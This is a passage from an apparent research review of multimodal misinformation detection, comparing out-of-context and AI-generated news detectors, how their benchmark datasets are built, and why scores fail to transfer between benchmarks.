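| Debate between GPT-4o models, 2024 | – | 91% | Lakara and colleagues |
| COVE, 2025 | – | 88% | Tonglet and colleagues |
| MMKD, 2025 | – | 90% | Gu and colleagues |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, not trained for the task, 2025 | F1 0.83 | 91% | Gu and colleagues |

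Where researchers tested the same system with and without the search, the search added roughly nine points. But more evidence can also lower accuracy. Qwen2-VL-72B was 91% accurate when given the captions and the names of people and things that the image search returned. When Gu and colleagues added descriptions of the photographs found by searching for the caption, its accuracy fell to 65%.

Progress since 2024 is less clear. Gu and colleagues describe MMKD's 90% as the best result so far, but their comparison leaves out RED-DOT and AITR, which had scored at least as high. Detectors with similar accuracy can also make different mistakes. The GPT-4o debate caught 99% of the false pairs, but its accuracy and recall imply that it also wrongly flagged about 17% of the genuine ones.

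*EXCLAIM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks up people and events in a database built from the NewsCLIPpings training set instead of searching the open web. The paper reports 4.3% higher accuracy than earlier systems that explain their verdicts. The database and the test pairs come from the same four news outlets, so the result is weak evidence of how well the system would work on photographs from other sources.

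### When the search returns the original caption

Papadopoulos and colleagues argue that the best systems may be matching captions rather than checking facts. Search engines index the four news outlets well, so a search for a photograph often returns its original article or a closely related one. If the pair is genuine, the original article contains the same caption that is being tested. A detector can then learn to label pairs by how closely the captions match, without checking whether the caption describes the event correctly.

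MUSE is a simple classifier that uses only the six pairwise similarities between the given photograph, the given caption, the best photograph found and the best caption found. It reached 90% accuracy, about the same as RED-DOT and slightly more than SNIFFER, which uses a large language model. One version still did well after training on only 710 examples. The median similarity between the given caption and the one found was 0.63 for genuine pairs and 0.32 for false ones.

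The similarity between the given photograph and its caption was enough alone to score 81%. Luo and colleagues had designed their last filter to prevent this, but they used a small version of CLIP and Papadopoulos and colleagues used a larger one, which probably explains much of the difference.

COVE provides further evidence for the objection. Before it does any reasoning, it applies three rules, two of which look for a found caption identical to the given one. Tonglet and colleagues report that these rules alone detected more than a third of the false pairs in a validation sample.

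Finding a photograph's original source is useful, since human fact-checkers do it too, but NewsCLIPpings makes this step unusually easy. With a real hoax, no newspaper has printed the caption next to the correct photograph, and a genuine photograph posted by a witness may have no earlier article.

Tonglet and colleagues accept the criticism and propose also measuring whether a system can work out what the photograph really shows. COVE predicts a photograph's source, date, place, purpose, people, objects and event before comparing these with the caption. The same facts also help with the next false caption for that photograph. In a small study, three students judged 90 new captions for 30 photographs, first without help and then with COVE's predictions. The share of their majority verdicts that were correct rose from 34% to 86%. For three others who read SNIFFER's explanations, the share rose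 from 39% to 60%.

The pages a search finds can be false. *Mitigating GenAI-Powered Evidence Pollution for Out-Of-Context Misinformation Detection* (2025) tests SNIFFER with AI-generated text among its evidence. Keeping only pages from the million most popular websites did not solve the problem, because social media sites are on that list and many small local news outlets are not. Checking the evidence itself worked better and improved SNIFFER's results on NewsCLIPpings by about 12%.

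### Tests on real miscaptioned photographs

Even within NewsCLIPpings, detectors tend to do poorly on kinds of news that were missing from their training data, according to Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Context Misinformation Detection via Variational Domain-Invariant Learning with Test-Time Training*. The drop is much larger on photographs from real hoaxes. Tonglet and colleagues ran several systems on both NewsCLIPpings and 5Pils-OOC, where guessing gives 50%:

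| System | Accuracy on NewsCLIPpings | Accuracy on 5Pils-OOC | False captions caught on 5Pils-OOC | True captions accepted on 5Pils-OOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RED-DOT | 90% | 47% | 51% | 43% |
| AITR | 94% | 53% | 24% | 81% |
| SNIFFER | 88% | 56% | 26% | 86% |
| COVE, with a classifier trained on NewsCLIPpings | 88% | 57% | 66% | 48% |
| COVE, with the language model Llama 3 | 87% | 58% | 83% | 33% |

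AITR has the best score on NewsCLIPpings but misses three out of four real-world false captions. COVE catches more of them, mostly because it rejects more captions, true and false alike. Its two-point lead in accuracy over SNIFFER could easily be due to chance in a test of this size.

RED-DOT and AITR labelled a 5Pils-OOC pair as false whenever the image search had returned any text. This fits the objection about matching, because a true caption in NewsCLIPpings usually resembles the text that the search finds. The true captions in 5Pils-OOC are new sentences written by GPT-4, so they have no close match on the web.

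The switch from artificial to real false captions can't explain the whole drop, because the photographs and search results changed too. The photographs are of lower quality, and most come from East Africa and South Asia. The search results include text in Amharic, Arabic, Hindi and Telugu, and the researchers had to use page titles because few pages had captions. A test on real hoaxes from British and American news might show a smaller drop.

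VERITE is a set of 1,000 annotated pairs that includes two kinds of false pair. In one, a true text is joined to the wrong photograph, which is how NewsCLIPpings makes its false pairs. In the other, the text fits the photograph in most respects but gives a false person, date or event. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained AITR on NewsCLIPpings and tested it on VERITE, where it caught 69% of the first kind but only 13% of the second. The false captions in the second kind were more similar than the true captions to the text that the search found, whereas in NewsCLIPpings the true captions were more similar. One possible reason is that the search returned copies of the false claims, or articles debunking them.

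The GPT-4o debate, which needs no training on artificial pairs, reached 85% accuracy on VERITE with both kinds of false pair included. Lakara and colleagues also report a recall of 96%. Because about two thirds of the pairs are false, these figures imply that the system wrongly flagged more than a third of the true ones. Search results for a well-known hoax may also include the fact-check itself, which would give the system the answer.

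The task remains hard for a system given only the photograph and the claim, even after training on real cases. In *UNMATCH*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained and tested a detector on 838 pairs that Snopes had checked, some with edited photographs. The detector compares each word of the claim with small regions of the image to find details that appear in only one of them. Its balanced accuracy was 71%.

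The missing information is usually about the photograph's origin. Llama 3's accuracy on 5Pils-OOC rose from 58% to 96% when Tonglet and colleagues replaced COVE's predictions with the correct facts about each photograph. GPT-4 had written the true captions from those same facts, so Llama 3 was bound to accept them, but it also caught 92% of the real-world false captions. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, COVE's predicted dates scored only 7 and its locations 29.

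## How are datasets of manipulated and AI-generated news made?

The false pairs in NewsCLIPpings can be labelled as false because the dataset's creators made them. Other researchers also make false examples from genuine news, but they change the content itself by altering or generating the image, the text or both.

For example, a researcher could use a language model to rewrite the true report of the Averley flood, turning the flood into a dam burst that killed forty people. An image generator could then make a picture of the broken dam. A program can do the same to 100,000 other reports and record which words and which part of each picture it changed.

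That record shows exactly what the program did, but not whether the resulting report is false, because a report can still be true after a word is changed.

### Edited faces and altered captions

Shao, Wu and Liu (2023), in *Detecting and Grounding Multi-Modal Media Manipulation*, built a dataset called DGM4 from VisualNews, the collection of captioned photographs that NewsCLIPpings also uses. They kept news about people and altered it in four ways:

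| Edit | What the program does | Items with this edit |
|---|---|---|
| Face swap | Replaces the largest face in the picture with a random celebrity's | 66,722 |
| Face attribute | Changes the expression to the opposite emotion, such as a smile to anger | 56,411 |
| Text swap | Replaces the caption with one that names the same person but means something different | 43,546 |
| Text attribute | Replaces emotional words with words of the opposite sentiment | 18,588 |

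The dataset has 230,000 pairs of pictures and text, of which 77,426 are unaltered. In 32,693 of the altered pairs, both the picture and the text were edited. The program records a box around each altered face and marks the altered words, so researchers can test whether a detector can locate the edits as well as recognize that a pair was altered. It also compresses, blurs or otherwise degrades the pictures in half of the pairs, because this can hide traces of editing.

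Shao and colleagues' detector, HAMMER, correctly labelled 86% of the pairs as altered or untouched, while flagging every pair as altered would give 66%. HAMMER found 68% of the altered words, and 75% of the words it marked were altered. On average, the overlap between its box and the true box was 76% of the area the two covered together.

Combining the picture and text helps much more with detecting text edits than image edits. On the data for image edits, a version of HAMMER given only the picture reached 86% accuracy, and the full version reached 87%. Since the caption hardly helped, the detector was probably recognising traces left by the editing software. On the data for text edits, the version given only the text reached 72%, and the full version reached 87%. A swapped caption is an ordinary sentence that a journalist wrote, so often only the picture shows that something is wrong.

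DGM4 tests whether a detector can find alterations, not whether it can find out what happened. If a program turns a politician's smile into a scowl, the report of the summit under the photo may still be accurate. Finding alterations is useful to a fact-checker but isn't enough to establish whether a story is true. *D-SECURE* (2026) describes a system that uses HAMMER only to find alterations, with a separate tool that searches the web for evidence about the claim.

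### Pairs that are entirely generated

For *MiRAGeNews*, Huang, Dugan and colleagues (2024) generated both the image and the caption in each false pair. They began with 6,500 New York Times photographs whose captions give the place and time of an event. For each one, GPT-4 wrote a fictional caption that "could be considered harmful or misleading" and kept all the names from the original. The image generator Midjourney then turned the new caption into a picture in the style of a news photograph. Huang and colleagues chose Midjourney partly for its lenient moderation, because other generators more often refuse to show public figures in invented events.

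The training and validation sets contain 12,500 pairs in total, and the in-domain test set contains 500. Four more test sets of 500 pairs each combine a publisher absent from the training data (the BBC or CNN) with an image generator also absent from it (DALL-E 3 or Stable Diffusion XL).

People often mistake the generated pairs for genuine ones. Huang and colleagues had 112 graduate students judge the pairs, with three students per pair, and took the majority answer. That answer was correct for 97% of the genuine pairs but only 46% of the generated ones.

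Their detector, MiRAGe, averages the output of an image detector and a caption detector. It reached 98.4% accuracy on the familiar sources and 83.7% on the unfamiliar ones. The table separates the two kinds of mistake, and includes a version of HAMMER that Huang and colleagues trained on the same data:

| Detector | Genuine pairs recognised: New York Times | Genuine pairs recognised: BBC and CNN | Generated pairs caught: Midjourney | Generated pairs caught: DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL |
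|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiRAGe, image part only | 99% | 83% | 97% | 71% |
| MiRAGe, caption part only | 90% | 59% | 76% | 92% |
| MiRAGe, both parts | 98% | 76% | 98% | 91% |
| HAMMER | 100% | 94% | 99% | 71% |

MiRAGe and HAMMER are both 82–84% accurate on unfamiliar sources, but a newsroom would see very different errors from each. Most of MiRAGe's drop in accuracy comes from false alarms. Its caption detector wrongly flagged four in ten genuine captions from the BBC and CNN, although it had done well on the New York Times. It seems to have partly learned the style of New York Times captions, and to flag captions written in other house styles. HAMMER rarely flagged genuine image-caption pairs, but it missed three in ten of the pairs with images from the new generators.

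The test is also less demanding for text than for images. GPT-4 wrote all the false captions with the same instructions, so the detector was never tested on text from an unfamiliar generator, a limitation Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

Huang and colleagues also gave the pairs to GPT-4o without training it. It caught 4% of the pairs with Midjourney pictures and more than 80% of those with DALL-E 3 pictures. They suspect that OpenAI, which makes both GPT-4o and DALL-E 3, trained GPT-4o on DALL-E pictures. A test with pictures from only one of these generators would have given a badly misleading impression of GPT-4o.

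### Collections that mix several kinds of falsehood

In MiRAGeNews, all of the false items and none of the genuine ones are AI-generated, so a detector can classify every item correctly just by recognizing AI content. MMFakeBench is closer to a fact-checker's work because it also includes false text and mismatched image-text pairs. A detector that only looks for generated images will miss many of its false items.

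Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Concept Graph Reasoning for Multimodal Misinformation Detection*, tested a system called PCGR on this dataset. A language model generates questions based on the system's mistakes, such as "Does the text exaggerate the event?" PCGR estimates the answer to each as a probability and combines the probabilities into a verdict. PCGR was 81% accurate at separating real from false, and 69% accurate with all four labels.

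In the same test, GPT-5 scored 59% on the real-or-false question and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 50%. *MM-VeriAgent* reports 87% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same benchmark, so the instructions, the selection of test items or the method of turning replies into labels must have differed a lot. A reader of only one of these papers could conclude that general-purpose models are useless at this task, or that they are better than any specialised detector.

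OmniFake combines material written by people with material altered by AI models. In *Towards Unified Multimodal Misinformation Detection in Social Media*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 49,034 real and 24,726 misleading posts from Fakeddit, a collection of Reddit posts. They then used AI models to alter other real posts, which added 53,523 items and brought the total to 127,283.

If the picture shows a person, Li and colleagues' program swaps the face or changes features such as the expression or age. For other pictures, it generates a new picture from a written description, replaces one object or the background, or changes the visual style. The language model Qwen3 rewrites the whole headline except for the names, or replaces a few key words, for example with their opposites. An automatic filter removes poor descriptions of pictures. Li and colleagues do not describe any human checks.

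The detector UMFDet classified 87% of the test items correctly into one of three classes, compared with 33% for random guessing. Its F1 score was 95% for AI-made items, 83% for misleading posts and 82% for real ones. GPT-4o, which was not trained for the task, reached 43% accuracy and recognised only 11% of the AI-made items.

OmniFake's three classes use inconsistent criteria. Two keep Fakeddit's forum-based labels, while the third depends on whether a model altered the item. If a generator redrew the photograph of the Averley flood from an accurate description and the headline stayed the same, OmniFake would count the item as AI-made deception, although the report would be as true as before.

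*M3A* has the same problem on a larger scale. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) gathered 708,425 genuine items from 60 news outlets and made more than six million falsified ones from them, some with audio and video. Their methods include swapping names, exchanging similar photographs, generating pictures from texts and texts from pictures, and presenting film stills as news. For one large group, they generated a picture from the original, true text. They acknowledge that this adds no false information but still count the items as falsified.

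*From Generation to Detection* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents MM-Health, a collection of 5,791 health articles from older datasets and 28,955 AI versions of them. GPT-4o summarised the topic of each article, and five smaller language models each wrote a new article from the summary. Five image generators made new versions of the pictures. Five people then reviewed the data and removed low-quality pairs.

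MM-Health labels reliability and origin separately, so Zhang and colleagues could compare human and AI versions of unreliable articles. Given only the text, GPT-4o had a macro-F1 on unreliable articles of 0.33 for the human versions and 0.18 for the AI versions. They seem to have calculated macro-F1 on one class at a time, so these values can't be compared with those for other datasets. The AI versions may be more persuasive. Some may also no longer be unreliable, because a language model given only a summary of an unreliable article might write a reliable one.

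### Weibo26 and its two labels

Shen and colleagues avoided most of these difficulties in Weibo26, which they published in September 2026. They collected Chinese news items from 2024 to 2026 and excluded satire and disputed opinions. Each true item needed support from authoritative or several reliable sources, and each false one needed a published debunking or fact-check. They kept some items as they were and used others as the basis for generated ones, which gave six types:

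| Type | Text | Image | Is the news true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, true | Original | Original | Yes |
| Original, false | Original | Original | No |
| Generated text, true | Written by a model to match the facts of a true report | Original | Yes |
| Generated text, false | Written by a model with a key fact changed, such as the place or outcome | Original | No |
| Generated image, true | Original | Generated to illustrate a true report | Yes |
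| Generated image, false | Original | Generated to illustrate a false report | No |

Two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-VL, wrote the texts, and six image generators made the pictures. Shen and colleagues left out any original item that served as the basis for a generated one, so that a detector can't simply compare the two.

Three people reviewed every item and had to agree before it entered the dataset. For generated items, they checked that a "true" version kept the facts of its source and that a "false" version clearly departed from them. If an item failed, the team changed the instructions and tried again, or dropped it. The veracity label is therefore based on human review as well as on what the program did.

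News items with AI-generated pictures can be labeled either true or false. One is a true report that students in Tai'an earn money by accompanying hikers up Mount Tai, and another is a false report that two people burned to death when a truck caught fire in a village.

Many true items in the dataset contain generated content. Of its 15,154 items, 9,571 contain generated content and 5,681 are false. Even if every false item contained generated content, 3,890 true items would too. The actual number is higher because some false items are original posts. If someone used a perfect detector of generated content to judge truth, they would therefore get at least 3,890 items wrong, and their accuracy could not exceed 74%. Labeling every item true would give an accuracy of 63%.

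Shen and colleagues trained versions of their detector, GAHR, to predict each label:

| What GAHR predicts | What it sees | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the news is true | Image and text | 91% | 96% |
| Whether the news is true | Text only | 89% | 95% |
| Whether the news is true | Image only | 64% | 68% |
| Whether a model generated the image | Image only | 99% | Over 99% |
| Whether a model generated the text | Text only | 82% | 91% |

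Given only the image, GAHR almost always identified whether a model had generated it, but it classified reports as true or false little better than a detector that labels every report true. The same six generators produced images for both true and false reports, so the traces they leave in an image don't indicate whether the report is true.

The 99% applies only to these six generators, since GAHR was trained on output from all of them. Generated text was harder to recognise, and the other detectors in the comparison were 77% to 81% accurate on it.

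The 89% for judging truth from text alone is surprisingly high for a detector that doesn't look anything up. It must be relying on topic and wording, which may differ between true and false posts because they come from different kinds of sources. Generated content doesn't seem to have made the task much harder, since the same design reached 93% on Weibo21 and 96% on Weibo17, which have no generated items.

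GAHR's accuracy on truth improved for all six types when Shen and colleagues also trained it on the origin labels. They conclude that information about origin helps a detector tell true news from false. That may be right, but part of the gain could come from the proportions of the six types, which may not match those on a real platform. Weibo26 also lacks the kind of fake that makes up MiRAGeNews, in which both the text and the image are generated.

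### Recent scores and ageing generators

| Dataset | Image generators and editing tools | Best recent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DGM4 | SimSwap, InfoSwap, StyleCLIP, HFGI (2020–2022) | 82% (2025) |
| MiRAGeNews | Midjourney 5.2, DALL-E 3, Stable Diffusion XL (2023) | 80% or 88%, depending on the test (2026) |
| M3A, image-text pairs only | Glide, Kandinsky, SD-Turbo (2021–2023) | 99% for generated images, 66% for swapped names (2024) |
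| MMFakeBench | 2024 or earlier | 87% for real or false, 72% for four labels (2026) |
| MM-Health | FLUX.1 and four versions of Stable Diffusion (2022–2024) | No comparable figure |
| OmniFake | SimSwap, E4S, HFGI, Stable Diffusion XL (2020–2023) | 87% for three classes (2025) |
| Weibo26 | FLUX, Hunyuan, Kandinsky, Kolors, PixArt, Stable Diffusion XL (2023–2024) | 91% for truth, 99% for image origin, 82% for text origin (2026) |

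Some of these scores are lower than older ones on the same dataset, but this doesn't mean that detectors have become worse, because the same detector can score differently in different tests. On DGM4, HAMMER reached 86% in Shao and colleagues' own test but 81% in Li and colleagues' test, where UMFDet scored 82%.

On MiRAGeNews, Yang and colleagues report 80% for PCGR and 61% for MiRAGe, whose creators had measured 84% on unfamiliar sources. Yang and colleagues describe MiRAGeNews as a test on unfamiliar sources, but they also say they divided each dataset into training, validation and test parts, so it isn't clear how their test relates to the original one. The simple detectors that Sharma and Patil trained on MiRAGeNews averaged 88%. With results this far apart, small differences between papers mean very little.

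By December 2026, every image generator in the table was more than two years old, even those in Weibo26, which was only three months old. The face-editing tools in DGM4 are older still, and they alter faces in existing pictures rather than create whole pictures. When Huang and colleagues tested a version of HAMMER trained only on DGM4, it detected only 8% of the pairs with Midjourney pictures.

The text models are slightly more recent. Weibo26 uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which dates from 2026, while MiRAGeNews uses GPT-4 and M3A uses models such as GPT-J and Llama 2. In principle, researchers can easily run the same program with new generators, but the old scores then no longer apply.

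### Do constructed fakes resemble real ones?

Even a dataset made with the latest generators might not resemble what deceivers make. Someone who wanted to spread a false story about the Averley dam would pick a claim that people were ready to believe, try several tools and keep the most convincing result. They would be unlikely to replace the mayor's face with a random celebrity's or swap a few adjectives for their opposites. Dataset creators, by contrast, produce hundreds of thousands of items from the same few instructions.

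Xu and colleagues provide good evidence that this matters. They tested CLIP on M3A before and after training. In the first test, CLIP compared a genuine image-text pair with its falsified version, and the pair whose image and text were more similar counted as real. In the second, the researchers trained a classifier on CLIP's vectors, using equal numbers of real and false items. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time in both tests.

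| How the false item was made | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Different person named in the text | 64% | 66% |
| Similar photograph from another story | 66% | 82% |
| Image generated from the true text | 55% | 98% |
| Image generated from a text with wrong names | 56% | 98% |

Training raised scores by 43 points on generated images but barely at all on swapped names. The results were the same whether the generator had worked from a true text or one with wrong names. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models recognised the generators' textures and patterns without understanding the content. A high score on generated images is therefore weak evidence that a model can detect a false story with a genuine photograph, or images from a generator with different textures.

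Constructed datasets can reach a size and level of detail that are hardly possible otherwise. M4FC has only 6,980 fact-checked claims, while DGM4 has 152,574 pairs altered by a program. Constructed datasets can also include the exact outline of an altered face in thousands of pictures, which no fact-checker marks. Most importantly, researchers can change one thing and leave the rest alone. Real posts with generated pictures also differ from other posts in topic, author and image quality, so it would be very hard to use them for a comparison like the one between the last two rows of the table.

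Some dataset creators also choose material as a deceiver would. Xu and colleagues generated several images for each text and kept the one that matched it best. They also avoided generators that refuse to depict celebrities. Reviewers for Weibo26 rejected false items that didn't support the intended story.

This is a convincing argument for using constructed datasets in experiments. It is a weaker argument for using their scores to predict how detectors will perform elsewhere, because a detector can do well on a million items by learning patterns specific to three generators, even if every label is exact. The labels also show whether an item is true only if someone has checked that the altered version is false, and this checking reduces the advantage in scale. Weibo26, which had three reviewers for every item, is about a fifteenth the size of DGM4.

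## Why do models that do well on one benchmark fail on another?

Detectors usually lose much of their accuracy when tested on a benchmark other than the one they were trained on. The most systematic evidence comes from Sharma and Patil, who ran 3,375 tests on three benchmarks in 2026. MMFakeBench mixes several kinds of falsehood, while detectors have to identify AI-generated image-caption pairs in MiRAGeNews and news articles that are likely disinformation in VLDBench.

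Sharma and Patil combined five image encoders, five text encoders, three ways of joining their output and three classifiers, which gives 225 designs. They trained each design on each of three benchmarks, making 675 detectors, but kept the encoders frozen and trained only the small classifiers at the end. Each detector was tested five times: once on held-out items from its own benchmark, once on each of the other two benchmarks, and twice more on its own benchmark, once without the images and once without the text.

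The main measure is macro-precision, which is precision averaged over the two classes. Random guessing gives about 50%, whatever the share of items in each class. The table shows averages over all 225 designs. The loss is how far these detectors score below detectors trained on the benchmark used for the test.

| Trained on | Tested on | Macro-precision | Loss | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
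| MMFakeBench | MiRAGeNews | 63% | 25 points | 68% | 58% |
| MMFakeBench | VLDBench | 55% | 8 points | 57% | 57% |
| MiRAGeNews | MMFakeBench | 63% | 11 points | 69% | 55% |
| MiRAGeNews | VLDBench | 49% | 14 points | 49% | 45% |
| VLDBench | MMFakeBench | 53% | 21 points | 55% | 49% |
| VLDBench | MiRAGeNews | 52% | 36 points | 53% | 51% |

The smallest loss was 8 points, for detectors trained on MMFakeBench and tested on VLDBench. Even detectors trained on VLDBench score only 63% on it, so the score had little room to fall, and the small loss doesn't show that MMFakeBench is good preparation for VLDBench.

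Better components helped much less when models were tested on a different benchmark from the one they were trained on. When training and testing used the same benchmark, the choice of image encoder changed macro-precision by about 7 points, and the best encoder, SigLIP, averaged 79%. In the transfer tests, SigLIP averaged 58%, level with the older CLIP.

### Part of the loss is a change of task

The three benchmarks' labels measure different things, so a detector can do what it learned to do on one benchmark and fail on another. For example, a perfect detector of AI-generated news would pass nearly all of VLDBench's articles as genuine, because they come from mainstream outlets and nearly all are probably human-written and illustrated with photographs. But about 57% of VLDBench's labels are "likely disinformation", so the detector would be about 43% accurate, with an AUROC of about 50%.

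The detectors trained on MiRAGeNews reached 45% accuracy and an AUROC of 49%, the worst result in the table. A flawless detector would score almost the same if it kept performing the task it was trained for, so this result provides very little evidence about how well these detectors recognise generated news from unfamiliar sources.

A similar effect may explain why detectors trained on MMFakeBench were 57% accurate on VLDBench. A detector that flagged every VLDBench article would have the same accuracy, and training on MMFakeBench, where 70% of the pairs are false, makes a detector more likely to flag what it sees.

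MMFakeBench and MiRAGeNews have more in common, because both count generated pictures as false. Detectors trained on one and tested on the other have an AUROC of 68% in one direction and 69% in the other, the highest for any pair of benchmarks in the table. This fits the explanation, but detectors both trained and tested on MiRAGeNews average 95%. Some of that gap still comes from the difference in task, since detectors trained on MMFakeBench also learn to flag false texts and mismatched image-text pairs.

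To find causes other than a change of task, researchers have to keep the task the same and change the data. Huang and colleagues did this when they tested their MiRAGe detector on new publishers and new image generators, and its accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. Much larger drops of this kind occur in text-only datasets. The usual explanation is that the detector has learned a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but has nothing to do with truth or origin. Text length and image file format can both be shortcuts.

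### Detectors that need only half of the pair

Image-text benchmarks often have unimodal bias, meaning that the image alone or the text alone reveals the label. A detector can then score well without making the comparison between image and text that the benchmark is meant to test.

Sharma and Patil looked for such dependence by removing one half of each pair at test time:

| Benchmark | Loss of macro-precision without the image | Loss without the text |
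|---|---|---|
| MiRAGeNews | 21.7 points | 6.5 points |
| MMFakeBench | 9.6 points | 6.6 points |
| VLDBench | 9.0 points | 1.4 points |
| Average | 13.4 points | 4.8 points |

Sharma and Patil conclude that visual evidence matters more than text. That is true of these detectors on these benchmarks, but it may not generalise. In MiRAGeNews every false pair has a generated picture, usually from Midjourney, so a detector can do well mostly by recognising generated pictures. On VLDBench the detectors had little text to use, because Sharma and Patil cut every text to 64 tokens, about 50 words, while the articles average 1,169 words.

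Accuracy in this test can also fall because the detectors were trained only on complete pairs. A pair with one half missing is unlike their training data, which can throw off the threshold between true and false. In one design on MiRAGeNews, removing the image cut accuracy from 92% to 65%, but AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell only from 97% to 87%. The detector could still rank most generated pairs above genuine ones from the captions alone.

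In Chinese social media posts, the text matters more than the image. On Weibo26, GAHR, the detector that Shen and colleagues built, was far more accurate with the text alone than with the image alone, which gave only 64% accuracy. On the older Weibo21, however, the image alone gave 86%. A picture by itself seldom shows whether a story is true, so the true and false posts in Weibo21 probably have different kinds of pictures.

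The clearest cases of unimodal bias are those in which a detector does better with half of the pair than with all of it. Papadopoulos and colleagues found this in two well-known test sets. They trained the same simple detector, a small neural network on top of CLIP, with images only, with texts only, and with both:

| Test items | Training data | Image alone | Text alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
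| VMU-Twitter | VMU-Twitter | 83.7% | 74.7% | 79.7% |
| COSMOS | CHASMA-D | 64.4% | 72.6% | 61.8% |
| Fakeddit | Fakeddit | 90.1% | 90.9% | 94.5% |
| NewsCLIPpings, text-similarity version | The same version | 53.7% | 50.0% | 84.3% |

On VMU-Twitter, the image-only detector also beat every published image-text system in the comparison, the best of which had reached 83.1%. The dataset consists largely of edited pictures, so the falsehood is usually in the image. Each training picture also appears with dozens of different tweets, so a detector learns to disregard the text. When Papadopoulos and colleagues gave their image-text detector one picture with three different captions, it classified all three pairs as true.

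These VMU-Twitter figures are slightly too high because Papadopoulos and colleagues used the test set to choose settings. They did this to make the comparison fair to several earlier systems, whose code shows that their developers had done the same. When they chose settings on separate data, the image-only detector still did better, reaching 81.0% against 76.7% for the image-text detector.

COSMOS has the opposite bias. Papadopoulos and colleagues classified 200 of its pairs and found that in 41% the claim was false and the picture only illustrated the subject, as when a claim about dead people voting appears with a picture of a polling station. The picture doesn't help a detector check such a claim, so it has to rely on the wording. CHASMA-D, the training data for the COSMOS row, pairs genuine news photographs with misleading Reddit captions, which gives a detector many examples from which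 to learn how misleading captions are written.

NewsCLIPpings behaves as its creators intended: the text alone is worthless, and the detector has to compare.

People may not notice this kind of bias by looking at the items. In *Unveiling Modality Bias* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025), three annotators judged 300 items from Fakeddit and 300 from MMFakeBench. An item counted as biased if the image or the text alone was enough to classify it, such as a picture of an impossibly fat cat or a text announcing that Hitler had come back to life. The annotators considered 75% of the Fakeddit items and 74% of the MMFakeBench items balanced. Yet Papadopoulos and colleagues' detectors were about 90% accurate on Fakeddit when given only the image or only the text. The annotators were judging what a person would need to decide, but a detector can use anything that differs between a joke forum and a news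 forum, including habits of phrasing and picture quality that people would not think of as evidence.

Lin and colleagues also built an automatic method for finding biased items, which combines three measures of how much a detector relies on the image and on the text. It agreed with the annotators on 79% of the Fakeddit items and 83% of the MMFakeBench items. Labelling every item as balanced would have given 75% and 74%, so the gain is modest. When the method used a different image-text detector, agreement on MMFakeBench fell to 60%. The method isn't yet reliable enough to remove biased items from a benchmark without human help.

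### How VERITE forces a comparison

Papadopoulos and colleagues built VERITE so that a detector has to use both halves. They started from 338 articles by Snopes and Reuters about genuine pictures with false captions, and proceeded in four steps:

1. They took the picture, the false caption and the true caption from the fact-check. They dropped the case if the false caption didn't misrepresent something about the picture.
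2. They removed words that give the answer away, such as "supposedly", and rewrote both captions in the same form, beginning "An image shows" or "Photograph showing".
3. They searched Google for a second picture that looked as though it could belong to the true caption but came from somewhere else.
4. They combined the two pictures and two captions into three pairs, one true and two false.

The old flood photograph that someone passed off as the Averley dam disaster would give these pairs, if it was really taken in a town called Lorvik:

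| Picture | Caption | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The Lorvik flood | "Photograph showing a flooded street in Lorvik" | True |
| The Lorvik flood | "Photograph showing a flooded street in Averley after the dam burst" | Miscaptioned |
| A flood in a third town | "Photograph showing a flooded street in Lorvik" | Out of context |

A detector that uses only images gives the same answer both times the Lorvik flood picture appears, so it gets one of the two wrong. A detector that uses only text does the same with the Lorvik caption. Papadopoulos and colleagues call this way of repeating images and captions "modality balancing."

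The balance is incomplete, because the Averley caption and the third picture each appear only once. A detector that could recognise every false caption by its style would label all 338 miscaptioned pairs correctly, and by calling every other pair true it would get another 338 right, for a total of 676 out of 1,000. The rewriting in step 2 is meant to prevent this. It seems to work fairly well, since the best text-only detector reached 44%, compared with about 33% for guessing. The best image-only detector reached 38%.

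To see what balancing contributes, Papadopoulos and colleagues also split VERITE into two separate tests. One of them contains only the true and the miscaptioned pairs, so no caption appears twice. The table compares the results for two kinds of training data:

| False captions in the training data | All three classes: image and text | All three classes: text alone | True or miscaptioned: image and text | True or miscaptioned: text alone |
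|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading Reddit captions (CHASMA-D) | 49% | 41% | 58% | 65% |
| News captions with swapped names | 48% | 34% | 59% | 59% |
| Guessing | 33% | 33% | 50% | 50% |

With balancing, the detector that sees the whole pair is clearly ahead. Without it, the text-only detector draws level or wins, as on COSMOS.

This is good evidence for the remedy, but balancing isn't the only difference between the two tests. The three-class detectors had also trained on out-of-context pairs from NewsCLIPpings, which encourage a detector to compare image and text. When Papadopoulos and colleagues added those pairs to the training data for the two-class test, the image-text detector led there too, by 61% to 58%. With the same kinds of training data, it led by 50% to 42% on the balanced test. So balancing widens its lead, but some of the difference in the table comes from the training data.

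Balancing a test set reveals a detector's bias but doesn't correct it. Papadopoulos and colleagues made CHASMA for training, along with CHASMA-D, a smaller version without repeated captions. For each genuine image-caption pair in VisualNews, a program randomly chooses either the photograph or the caption, then finds the closest match to it among 400,000 misleading captions from Fakeddit. This is meant to keep the exaggeration and irony of text that people really write, which is missing from captions falsified by swapping names. In a sample of 100 false pairs, the researchers judged that 73 were real image-text misinformation. Six were accidentally true, including a picture of firefighters at a fire with the caption "Firemen battling a blaze".

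Adding CHASMA-D to the training data raised the best three-class accuracy on VERITE from 48% to 52%, but the detector that reached 52% still recognised only a third of the miscaptioned pairs. CHASMA has an obvious shortcut of its own, because journalists wrote all the true captions and Reddit users wrote all the false ones. On held-out CHASMA items, a text-only detector is 90% accurate, compared with 91% for one that uses both image and caption.

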